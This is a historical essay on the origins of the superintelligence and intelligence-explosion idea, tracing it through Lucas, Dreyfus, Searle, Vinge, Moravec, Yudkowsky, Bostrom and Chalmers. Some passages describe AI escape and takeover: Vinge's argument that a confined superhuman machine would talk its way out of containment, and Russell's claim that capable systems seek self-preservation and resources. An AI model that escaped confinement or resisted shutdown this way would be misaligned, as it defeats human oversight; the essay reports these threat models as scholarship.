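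In 1962 C. H. Whiteley replied in *Minds, Machines and Godel: A Reply to Mr Lucas* that nobody should settle the matter by a "logical conjuring-trick". His counterexample was a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, which hardly makes him inferior to them.

Even if Lucas was right, superintelligence would remain possible. He writes that machines are undoubtedly superior in some respects, and that the question they cannot answer is "rather niggling, even trivial". His argument applies even to a machine that is much better than people "in nearly all respects". Such a machine would be a superintelligence, and one unprovable formula would not stop it from designing a better machine. Lucas considered the superiority of machines irrelevant because he was discussing whether minds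 and machines are the same.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* says that the argument, if it succeeds, refutes strong artificial intelligence, which it defines as the view that a machine could in principle have the same cognitive abilities as humans. However, a machine could be superintelligent without having all the abilities that humans have.

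### "A mind of its own"

Lucas comes closest to the idea of an intelligence explosion near the end of his paper, where he discusses Turing's comparison of minds to atomic piles. He interprets Turing as suggesting that machines change in kind once they are complex enough. This is closer to von Neumann's version of the idea than to Turing's own.

Lucas allows that above a certain level of complexity, a machine might become unpredictable even in principle, do intelligent things that nobody programmed into it, and "begin to have a mind of its own". But he says it would then no longer be a machine in the relevant sense, because one could not understand the whole from its parts. It would be a mind, and people would have two ways of creating minds, by having children and by building very complicated systems of valves and relays.

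This makes Lucas's position safer but less interesting. If anything that can answer its Gödel question is by definition not a machine, no artefact can refute him. It also means he accepts artificial minds, and Good's argument would apply to them even if Lucas refused to call them machines. But he does not ask whether such a mind could be larger, faster or longer-lived than ours, or what would happen if it began building minds itself.

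Good replied to Lucas in "Human and Machine Logic" (1967), two years after his paper on the ultraintelligent machine. His objection concerns the endless series of improved machines. A machine can add its unprovable formulas one after another. A person can then find the formula missed by the machine that adds them all, but an improved machine can add that one too and start a new series. Counting these steps soon requires infinite numbers, then larger infinite numbers, and no single rule names all the numbers required. Good argued that the contest becomes one of counting through these numbers, at which people have no obvious advantage.

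Lucas published a rejoinder in 1968. His 1961 paper had compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent has to produce one definite machine and Lucas has to find a flaw in only that one. On these terms he does not have to count further than every machine, but the one his opponent produces might still be too complicated for any person to analyse.

Good returned to the subject in 1969, in a note called "Gödel's Theorem Is a Red Herring". The note brought him into direct contact with a philosopher of mind, but he had already published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, so this contact could not have been its source. The limit they discussed, which comes from Gödel's theorem, also does not affect his 1965 argument.

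### Dreyfus on skill and common sense

Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, asked in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) whether human intelligence is a matter of following rules. AI researchers at the time were mostly trying to write down facts about the world and rules for using them. Dreyfus thought this would fail outside closed worlds such as games. To understand an ordinary conversation, a program has to pick out the relevant facts, and if it uses another rule to do so, it also has to determine when that rule is relevant. He argued that people rarely face this problem because they have bodies, needs and skills, and are already in a situation where some things matter.

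He also criticised the researchers for treating early successes as steps towards general intelligence. He wrote that, by that standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

Unlike Lucas, Dreyfus predicted that machines would fail at ordinary tasks. If he was right about every possible machine, superintelligence is impossible. But his best arguments concern explicit facts and rules, and they apply much less clearly to a machine that learns its skills from examples. His predictions could also be tested, and some failed. He was dismissive of computer chess in 1965, and a program beat him two years later.

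Dreyfus mentions superintelligence by name at the end of the book. He warns that people may come to think of themselves as computers, and says the risk is "subintelligent human beings" rather than superintelligent computers. He evidently expected readers to recognise the idea, but didn't discuss it in detail because he thought he had already shown that computers could not match ordinary people.

### Searle's Chinese room

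John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, published "Minds, Brains, and Programs" in 1980 in response to programs that answered questions about simple stories. Such a program might read that a man was served a hamburger burnt to a crisp and stormed out without paying, and infer that he did not eat it. Some people said the program understood the story. Searle asked whether running a program could ever be enough for understanding.

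Searle imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. In his 1990 retelling for Scientific American, people outside hand in small bunches of symbols, and he uses the rule book to decide which symbols to hand back. He plays the part of the computer, and the rule book is the program. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Yet he understands no Chinese, and he concludes that a computer doesn't either, since it has nothing he lacks.

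The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this assumes what he has to prove, because a system inside his head might understand what he does not.

The machine in this argument performs exactly as well as a person, because Searle wanted to show that even perfect performance does not prove understanding. The argument also applies to a machine that performs better than a person. If the rule book produced better Chinese poetry than anyone had ever written, or a design for a better rule book, Searle would still say that nobody in the room understood the result. His conclusion is therefore compatible with superintelligence and an intelligence explosion, if "intelligence"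 refers to what the machine does.

### Searle's review of Bostrom

Thirty-four years later, Searle did write about superintelligence, in an October 2014 review of Bostrom's book in The New York Review of Books. In a passage that Bill Hibbard's *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014) quotes, he wrote that superintelligent computers have, literally speaking, "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He concluded that there is no real danger of them rising up and killing us all by themselves. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) presented this as an attempt to reassure people.

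MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), published while Muehlhauser ran the institute, quotes more of the argument. Searle says that if we fear a malicious superintelligence, its malice has to be real, and that malice cannot be real without consciousness. He likewise argues that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not literally play chess, because it was not conscious of its queen or of anything else.

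MIRI replies with a different chess game, in which you are trapped on a giant board and Deep Blue moves a robotic knight that can crush you. You would want to know which positions Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so. You would not care whether it meets a philosopher's definition of a chess player.

MIRI is an interested party, since it worked on the danger that Searle denied, but it also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who gives a reason to expect harm without malice. Russell says the concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means how well they serve the objective people gave it. If the objective mentions only some of the things the machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a factory controller told only to maximise output may release any amount of smoke to produce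 slightly more. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

Bostrom had anticipated the objection. MIRI quotes him as saying that his definition of superintelligence is noncommittal about conscious experience. It also quotes a note in which he disagrees with Searle about whether machines can have real intentionality (thoughts that are about something) but calls the question irrelevant to his book.

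Searle also weakens his case by accepting that machines without minds could kill us, since he finds it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human in sight. Russell's scenario differs mainly in that the programmer causes the harm by mistake. In 2012, as MIRI recounts, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in forty-five minutes. The software had no malice, but it cost the firm $440 million because its owners could not stop it soon enough.

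The Chinese room makes Searle's reassurance harder to defend. If a machine can answer like a native speaker without understanding Chinese, it is hard to see why another couldn't plan like a general without wanting to win. Searle would need to show that some things require consciousness, but his own argument assumes that conversation does not. MIRI concedes that a machine might have to be conscious to match human planning, since nobody knows why consciousness evolved. If so, any superintelligence that engineers built would be conscious, even if they did not intend it to be.

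Superintelligence requires machines that can do the work that takes thought when people do it, but those machines need not really think. Among the philosophers who denied that machines can really think, only Dreyfus gave reasons that would also rule out superintelligence.

### The three tests in reverse

One can also ask whether the philosophers knew about superintelligence, whether their arguments needed it, and where they got it from.

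Unfamiliarity with the idea of superintelligence is not a good explanation for why academic philosophers of mind wrote so little about it. Lucas was replying to Turing's 1950 paper, which raises the possibility of machines cleverer than people, and he argued with Good in print. Putnam grew up reading science fiction.

None of the main arguments in academic philosophy of mind after Turing required a machine more intelligent than a human. Putnam could use a robot of ordinary ability, and Lucas needed only a machine that could not prove one formula. Searle's room only had to answer as well as a native speaker. Even Scriven could have asked his honest robot whether it was conscious without supposing that it was more capable than people. Most of these philosophers were trying to understand the human mind, and they would have learned little about it from a better machine.

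Where superhuman machines do appear in this literature, the idea often came from outside the philosophy of mind. Putnam names science fiction as a source, Wiener was thinking about machines that learn to pursue goals, and Dreyfus was attacking the forecasts of AI researchers. Scriven is the exception, as he seems to have reached the idea by examining human abilities one at a time.

People who thought about using machines could reach the idea of superhuman machines faster than academic philosophers. Time's *Machines with Experience* describes a talk in which a Dr. Gill imagined a machine that learns surgery by watching surgeons. He expected it to take over once it reached the human level and then to keep improving, "far surpassing humans", since he had no reason to think it would stop learning at that point.

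The philosophers' near-silence is therefore good evidence that debating machine minds does not naturally lead to the idea of superintelligence. The best-known works in philosophy of mind from these decades contain one clear prediction that machines will surpass us, Scriven's, and no account of an intelligence explosion. A less famous paper may contain such an account, and some philosophers may have thought the possibility too remote to discuss. Good recalled that when Turing wrote his 1950 paper, most scientists denied that intelligent machines were feasible.

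It is weaker evidence about what Good himself owed to the debate. He could have taken something from it that most other participants overlooked, as he perhaps did when he reviewed Hartree in 1951. Philosophers of mind had his argument available from 1965, but David Chalmers, one of the best known among them, did not analyse it at length until 2010.

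## From Vinge to Bostrom, and rival accounts of the idea's origin

While philosophers of mind did not take up Good's argument, a novelist, a roboticist, the members of an internet mailing list and a young philosopher gave the idea its present form. Their citations show what they had read, but not always where they got the idea, because an author may think of something independently and look for predecessors afterwards.

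### The story nobody could write

Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he said that he first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published a short piece about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* he calls that piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Ten years later NASA asked him for a talk, and in the essay he wrote for it he also tried to look at the idea's precursors.

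That essay quotes Good and von Neumann, but the quotations don't show that Vinge got the idea from either of them. Burden et al. write that he draws heavily on Good's formulation. He does in the 1993 text, but he names nobody in the 1983 passage that the dictionary quotes. He wrote there that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a point as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He thought this already haunted science-fiction writers, who could not set a realistic story more than a century ahead without a nuclear war to hold up progress.

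Vinge had met this difficulty in the 1960s. In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee made more intelligent by a computer link. Vinge later recalled that he proposed a sequel about the first human to get the same treatment, and that the editor, John W. Campbell, told him he couldn't write that story and neither could anyone else. Campbell had written about F-1 and F-2 in 1932, and this exchange is the nearest thing to a direct link between his story and the modern idea. But Campbell's reply was about the difficulty of imagining a superior mind, and Vinge did not say that he took the chain of self-improving machines from Campbell.

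Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He suggested that engineers might build a superhuman computer, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, close links with computers might make people superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

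For the first route, Vinge started from the debate on machine thought, observing that most of the controversy about AI was over whether a machine could equal a human. If it could, he had little doubt that people could build something more intelligent shortly afterwards. Turing had taken the same step on the radio in 1951. Vinge gave a shorter version of the argument when asked whether computers will ever be as smart as humans. His answer, "Yes, but only briefly", opens Muehlhauser and Salamon's (2012) review of the evidence.

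Vinge supported the runaway with an analogy. Natural selection tries out changes on living animals, which is slow. People can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, and he saw no reason why this progress should not include creating even better minds. The analogy gives much more reason to expect one great acceleration than to expect each later round to be shorter than the last.

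Vinge thought that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine, Vinge argued, would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. This is unfair to Good, who had mentioned human extermination in his 1958 lecture, but Vinge cites only the 1965 paper. Vinge also said that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary technical progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essential point. His thirty numbered sources do not include Turing. Nine are fiction, including two of his own stories and Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which a law forbids machines made in the likeness of the human mind.

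Vinge also argued against the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to control superhuman machines by confining them and examining what they produced. He compared such a machine to a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about 114 years to think in one of the masters' hours, and Vinge had little doubt that he would find helpful advice that would also set him free. Vinge called this advantage in speed "weak superhumanity", as distinct from "strong superhumanity", which would be a difference in kind. He doubted that speed mattered most, because a dog's mind run at enormous speed might not reach any human insight in a thousand years of doggy living.

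Vinge listed the philosophical arguments of Searle and Roger Penrose among the reasons the Singularity might never happen. Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued partly from Gödel's theorem that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do. Vinge expected that if either man was right, hardware would stop improving because engineers could not automate the design work. That might follow from Penrose's view, but it does not follow from Searle's, which sets no limit on what a machine can do. Vinge seems to have missed this because he wrote of computers that are both "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, and so did not separate the question of whether a machine could be conscious from the question of how intelligent it could be.

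Even so, only one of the four routes in his argument depends on the debate. He later described his claim as narrow. In an interview excerpted on an Elon University page, he says that if we ever make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to smarter ones, "and that's it".

### Moravec's arithmetic

Vinge took his confidence about dates largely from Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that robots would take over their own construction and improve themselves ever faster without human help. He compared this with the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first living things were crystals, and that organic molecules began as their helpers and later replaced them. Moravec expected machines to replace flesh in the same way. Like Butler, he reasoned from evolution, but the machines Butler imagined needed people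 to improve them.

Moravec's main addition was an estimate of the computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. Roboticists knew roughly how much calculation a computer needs to find edges in a picture, a task the human retina also performs. Moravec scaled this figure up to the whole brain and compared the result with the falling price of computing. His estimate shifted the question from whether a machine can think to how many operations per second it would need. It did not settle whether a machine can think, because even a fast enough computer needs a suitable program to do anything intelligent.

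Vinge describes a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992 on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist in non-biological materials, a view that Putnam and other functionalists had defended. They disagreed about how close computer hardware was to matching the brain. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that it was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another suspected that single neurons do so much computing that the machines might be too slow by a factor of ten billion.

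An error of that size would matter less than it seems to, as long as computers kept getting faster at a steady rate. If speed doubles every eighteen months, computers make up a thousandfold shortfall in about fifteen years and a shortfall of ten thousand million times in about fifty. People who trusted the trend could therefore be wrong by a huge factor and still expect superhuman machines within a lifetime.

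Moravec did use the philosophy of mind in another part of the book. He imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time, while the patient stays awake. He argued that the patient would survive, because a person is a pattern and not a particular piece of matter. This argument matters to anyone who hopes to live on as a program, but the robots in the rest of the book could overtake us even if it is wrong.

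### The Extropians and Yudkowsky

In the 1990s people discussed Vinge's and Moravec's ideas on the Extropians mailing list. Its members were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Max More, a philosopher who wrote his doctoral thesis on personal identity, had founded the Extropian movement with a friend.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) wrote the fifteen selected posts from a two-week debate on Vinge's singularity that September. Hal Finney, a programmer, opened it by asking whether people could understand "posthumans". Robin Hanson, an economist who doubted that change would be so abrupt, wrote four of the posts, and Vinge wrote two. The debate started from Vinge's claim about what nobody can foresee, not from Turing's question.

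Two of the other posts are by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then nineteen. By his own account, he had come across the singularity as a teenager in a collection of Vinge's stories, in Vinge's remarks on "Bookworm, Run!". In "Staring into the Singularity" (1996), he asked what happens if computing speed doubles every two years and computers then start doing the research. He answered that each doubling would take less time than the last, as in the series Solomonoff had described in 1985, and that all of them would happen within four years. His argument depends on the same doubtful assumptions as Solomonoff's.

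Yudkowsky then moved from faster hardware to better programs. He used the term "seed AI" for a program designed to understand and rewrite itself. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build one. He expected that the first such machine to pass the human level would potentially have "nearly absolute physical power over our world" (quoted in Burden et al.). At that time he thought the solution was to give it the right goals from the start. The institute later stopped trying to build advanced AI and worked on making it safe.

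In 2007 Yudkowsky separated three ideas that people had been calling the singularity: accelerating change, as in Kurzweil's growth curves; Vinge's limit to prediction; and the intelligence explosion, which he credited to Good. He pointed out that none of the three implies the others. Yudkowsky defended the third idea, although Vinge had first interested him in the subject.

He had some contact with the debate on machine thought. He has often praised Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book that discusses Turing's test and Lucas's argument at length. But the argument for self-improvement in his early writings relies on a program's ability to alter its own code, and his argument that such a program would not automatically share our motives relies on evolution, which gave people their motives and would not have shaped the machine.

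### Bostrom adds a sentence about consciousness

Nick Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence as a student in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics. Two early versions survive. In the version of 10 December 1997, he defined superintelligence only by how well it performs, and added that it could run on a computer, on brain tissue grown in a laboratory or on anything else (Bostrom, 1997). The later version, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), adds a sentence that leaves open whether the superintelligence is conscious.

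The same addition appears in a post of 4 August 1998 to the Extropians list, so Bostrom made it within eight months. Somebody may have raised the question, or he may have foreseen it. Either way, the paper already contained its argument, including the feedback loop, before he mentioned consciousness, and the new sentence changed none of it. This is unusually direct evidence that the argument did not depend on the question of machine consciousness. Bostrom, a philosopher, knew that question and set it aside.

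The argument itself is mostly about hardware. Bostrom multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses on each, the signals each synapse carries per second and the bits in each signal:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this down to 10¹⁷ operations a second and treated it as roughly an upper limit. Moravec's latest estimate, based on the retina, was 10¹⁴. The fastest computer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹², so if speed doubled every twelve to eighteen months, a computer would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. For the software, he made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists might learn the brain's basic principles in about fifteen years. In a 2005 postscript, he reported that an IBM machine had passed Moravec's figure but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In a 2008 postscript, he put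 the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than half.

Bostrom moves from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few lines. AIs would help to build better AIs, which would help to build better ones still. He also argues that programs could copy one another's skills, so that one machine could immediately acquire what another had spent years learning. This improves on Turing's idea of machines that sharpen their wits by conversation, though Bostrom does not mention Turing there. He gives no source for the feedback loop, and the 1997 reference list does not include Good, Turing or Vinge. He relies on Moravec in the text, and in the later version he thanks Finney and Hanson for their suggestions.

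The mailing list post shows more clearly what Bostrom had absorbed. *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998) calls superintelligence "the last invention that humans will ever need to make", a slight rewording of Good's phrase, and repeats Vinge's point about a dog's brain, but it names neither man. By 1998 these ideas had become commonplace among transhumanists.

Bostrom did credit Good in *Superintelligence* (2014), writing that he "might have been the first to enunciate the essential aspects" of the scenario (the passage is available on the e-book service Bookmate). The hedge is sensible, because Campbell had already described a self-improving machine in fiction, and Good's own versions of 1959 and 1962 preceded the 1965 passage that Bostrom quotes. The book also takes the idea of a learning machine from Turing's 1950 paper. Bostrom discusses Turing's child machine and distinguishes it from a seed AI, because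 a child machine mostly fills a fixed structure with knowledge, while a seed AI improves the structure.

Bostrom, in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter, tells readers that this is not a book about "technological acceleration". He based his case on a more specific account of how fast a machine might improve. The rate of improvement equals the effort going into it, which he called optimisation power, divided by the difficulty of improving the machine further, which he called recalcitrance:

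dI/dt = O/R

If the machine supplies most of the effort itself, O grows with its intelligence, I. If difficulty stays constant, growth is then exponential. If difficulty falls in proportion as intelligence rises, the rate of growth is proportional to I², which produces the runaway in Ord's model. If difficulty rises as fast as intelligence, growth is only steady. The equation doesn't determine which of these cases is true, but it shows what people who disagree about an explosion have to argue about, and nothing in it refers to whether the machine thinks.

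### Eugenics and the transhumanists

Two recent critics, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher and historian Émile Torres, trace these ideas to a different origin. In a 2024 paper, they argued that the current race to build artificial general intelligence grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement, by way of transhumanism. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of seven related movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism and the singularitarianism that Yudkowsky promoted.

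They have substantial evidence. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In 2002 Bostrom included "dysgenic" pressures in a list of possible threats to humanity's future, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, though he thought genetic engineering would make these pressures irrelevant. In the 1990s he had also sent the Extropians mailing list a message asserting that black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised for it in 2023.

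Transhumanists reply that they want individuals free to change themselves, whereas Huxley's colleagues wanted society to control who had children. The sociologist James Hughes and the scientist Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 that the label groups together people who disagree about nearly everything and ignores transhumanists on the political left. These replies partly answer a charge of shared guilt, but they don't rule out a line of descent, since a movement can reject its predecessors' methods and keep their aims.

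Fiction offers unexpected support for the eugenic account. In *Last and First Men* (1930), the British novelist Olaf Stapledon described a human species that creates giant living brains. The brains take control, recognise their own limits and design another human species better than themselves. Campbell wrote about machines designing their superiors two years later, but Stapledon's designers were biological. The process takes ages, so it isn't an explosion, though it does involve designed minds designing better ones. Vinge lists a different novel by Stapledon among his sources, but nobody has shown that Good took anything from Stapledon.

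### "Specially bred men and women"

Good himself wrote about breeding people for intelligence. In his 1962 essay, he wrote that if machine intelligence has a ceiling, the main hope of explosive progress in science and the arts "will come from specially bred men and women". He recommended an article by R. A. McConnell on breeding people of greater genius than anyone had ever known. He also suggested that the ceiling might last only until these geniuses worked on the problem.

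This is plainly eugenics, and Good showed no discomfort with it. He treated breeding people and building machines as two means to the same end, and thought one might help with the other. Ashby had made a similar comparison six years earlier, likening the search for a genius to the Romans' hope of breeding stronger slaves. Breeding was evidently an obvious alternative to building machines. Good was also a statistician, and Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, were all committed eugenicists.

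But in Good's essay breeding is the fallback. He bet that the ceiling does not exist, in which case the bred geniuses are unnecessary. His argument from a lizard to Newton and then to a better machine is unchanged if we delete the sentence about them. The dates also support this reading, since Good had written in 1951 about a machine that does its own programming and in his 1958 lecture about machines designing machines, and neither passage depends on breeding people. An origin in eugenics would require that Good thought about breeding first and then moved on to machines, and we can't tell from one sentence whether he did.

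The idea long persisted as a second option. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom ruled out large-scale selective breeding as slow and politically and morally unacceptable, but estimated how much parents might raise a child's IQ by choosing among embryos. He suggested that people enhanced in this way might speed up work on AI, as Good had half-jokingly suggested of his geniuses. Gebru and Torres are right that the two projects have been linked, but in both Good and Bostrom the argument about machines does not depend on improving humans.

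### Intelligence as a title to rule

Good's sentence fits better with the philosopher Stephen Cave's account. In "The Problem with Intelligence" (2020), Cave argued that Europeans have long used claims about intelligence to justify power. Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature because they lacked the capacity to deliberate. Colonial governments claimed that the peoples they ruled were less intelligent and benefited from being ruled, and in the twentieth century intelligence tests made such rankings look scientific. Cave suggests that people who have learned to associate intelligence with dominance will naturally expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them.

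This could explain why Turing's listeners in 1951 may not have noticed that he gave no argument for his last step, from superior machines to ruling ones. The association is also easy to find in later writers. In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to a question from the website Edge, Bostrom (2009) says that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains' ingenuity, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth.

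Bostrom's sentence, however, is a claim about people and other animals, and it is largely true. A person can notice that humans keep tigers in zoos without believing that clever people deserve to rule. Vinge's prisoner escapes because he can plan faster than his masters, regardless of what anyone thinks he deserves. People also feared a takeover by machines before intelligence tests existed. Butler's machines of 1863 win because we cannot do without them, and Čapek's robots win by force. Cave's history therefore explains why the fear of superintelligence seems obvious, and to whom, better than it explains who first had the idea.

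### Apocalypse and extinction

Readers noticed the resemblance to religion early. Burden et al. mention that the astronomer Martin Rees compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), drawing mainly on the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil. In Jewish and Christian apocalypses, people who feel out of place in a corrupt world expect a new one soon, where they will live in purified bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in the hope that machines will transform the world and that we will leave our bodies and join them as programs. *What Was Artificial Intelligence?* also describes forecasts that AI will bring either deliverance or a robotic apocalypse.

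Vinge's essay gives Geraci some support. Vinge writes about benevolent gods, near-immortality and a place where "we can truly know one another", and he approvingly quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it passes beyond our comprehension. But he also says the new era is too different to fit into "the classical frame of good and evil", and an apocalypse has no point without good and evil. In the interview on Elon University's page, he separates his own claim from the "apocalyptic visions" in circulation.

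A shared pattern is also not evidence of borrowing. Good argued that machines able to design machines would produce better ones. That argument doesn't depend on his 1958 remark that the explosion might lead either to Utopia or to human extermination, or on his 1962 pun about machines as a *deus ex machina*, and it contains no promise to anyone. Geraci's evidence comes mostly from books written decades later for a public that wanted to know what the future held for them.

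Thomas Moynihan's *X-Risk* (2020) distinguishes the religious ending from the secular one. An apocalypse completes a moral order and gives everything its meaning, whereas extinction removes the people who could find any meaning, and the universe goes on without them. According to Moynihan, Europeans could hardly conceive of extinction before the Enlightenment, because they assumed that nature was full of reasoning beings and would never permanently lose anything of value. Fossils of vanished animals and better knowledge of the heavens gradually undermined this confidence. Torres, in a 2023 history of the same idea, places the decisive change later, in the 1850s, when physicists concluded that the Earth would one day be unable to support life.

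Whichever date is right, the idea was available to Butler in 1863. Good's "zombie world" of 1970 is extinction in Moynihan's sense, not an apocalypse in Geraci's. Moynihan explains how people came to see what they could lose through extinction. A comet or a cooling sun would do the same damage, so his history doesn't include the mechanism of one machine designing another.

### Why a movement wanted the idea

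The rival histories look weaker than they are if we read them only as answers to who had the idea first. Wilks (2019), an AI researcher, traces superintelligence to Good in 1965 and Turing in 1951, and argues that science fiction was a motivation for the idea's revival in Bostrom's book. His claim about science fiction is open to dispute, but he is right to treat the origin and the revival as separate events. Good's paper had been in print for a quarter of a century before the Extropians made its conclusion part of a programme, so they must have had reasons for doing so that Good didn't supply.

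One reason appears in Bostrom's post to the list, where he wrote that transhumanists "tend to want to grow into and become superintelligences themselves", by improving their brains or by uploading their minds to computers. Huxley's hopes for a better humanity, the value people put on intelligence and the old wish to escape death all help to explain why that prospect attracted them. None of these was necessary for the argument about machines that design machines, and a historian can accept most of what Gebru, Torres, Cave and Geraci say about the movement without tracing the argument's origin to it. The computing trends that Moravec publicised also mattered, because they made a remote possibility seem like something a young member of the list might live to see.

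The debate on machine thought played a larger part in this adoption than in the first statements of the idea. If Searle is right that running a program is never enough for a mind, the explosion could still happen, but a person who uploaded his brain to join it would be dead, and the program that replaced him would understand nothing. A transhumanist who hoped to become a superintelligence therefore needed functionalism to be true, while Good did not, because he only wanted the machine to do the work.

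## Philosophers test the argument, 2010 to 2026

The philosopher David Chalmers became interested in superhuman machines as a student, before he first heard the word "singularity" in 1997. He returned to the subject after Yudkowsky's institute invited him to speak at its 2009 Singularity Summit. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) rewrote Good's 1965 argument as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He thought academics had neglected the idea, perhaps because it seemed speculative.

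### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers used three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
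3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

Each step holds only "absent defeaters". Defeaters are obstacles, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, that stop capable designers from using their ability. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he was claiming much less than Vinge had. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over a half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

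He gave two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster.

Critics of machine minds had attacked premise 1, and Chalmers found a way to defend it while accepting much of what they said. The argument does not require AI to be a computer, so engineers might still build an artificial system that uses whatever processes the brain uses, even if Lucas and Penrose are right that the mind is more than a computer, or Dreyfus is right that it does not follow rules. This defense weakens the premise's claim that AI will arrive "before long". If intelligence depends on a quantum process that nobody has identified, as Penrose believed, nobody can say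 how many centuries it will take to copy.

Chalmers dealt with Searle's objection by stipulating that, for the purposes of his argument, intelligence is measured entirely by behaviour. Machines that produce superintelligent results would transform the world, he wrote, "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent". Consciousness becomes important in his paper only after he has finished the argument for an explosion, when he asks whether a person who uploads his mind to a computer would be conscious and would still be the same person.

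Premise 2 requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain has the same problem, since making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. But designers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. So premise 2 is much more plausible if the first human-level AI is a learning machine than if it is a copied brain.

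### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers supports premise 3 by presenting Good's reasoning as a chain. The first machine more intelligent than its maker should be able to design a better machine than its maker could. That second machine should be an even better designer, and so on until the chain reaches AI++. Good took for granted that the chain would continue. Chalmers identified the assumption behind this, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, and called it the proportionality thesis.

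Suppose the best human designers score 100 on some scale of intelligence. In one case, every machine designs a successor that scores 10% higher than it does. In the other, the gains halve each time, from 10 points to 5, then 2.5, and so on.

| Generation | Gains of 10% each time | Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 … points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 117.5 |
| 4 | 146.4 | 118.8 |
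| 8 | 214.4 | 119.9 |

The machines pass 200 at the eighth generation if the gains are steady, but never reach 120 if the gains halve each generation. Chalmers states the shrinking gains as percentages of the current level, which raises the limit to about 121. In both cases, every machine is more intelligent than any person and designs a better machine, so most of Good's steps are true, but only steady gains lead to an explosion. The two cases are identical after one generation, so people who had watched a machine build a better machine only once could not tell which case they were in.

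The results in the table depend on returns to effort, meaning how much improvement a given amount of design ability produces. They would be the same whether or not the machines really think, and the debate on machine thought gives no reason to expect one column more than the other.

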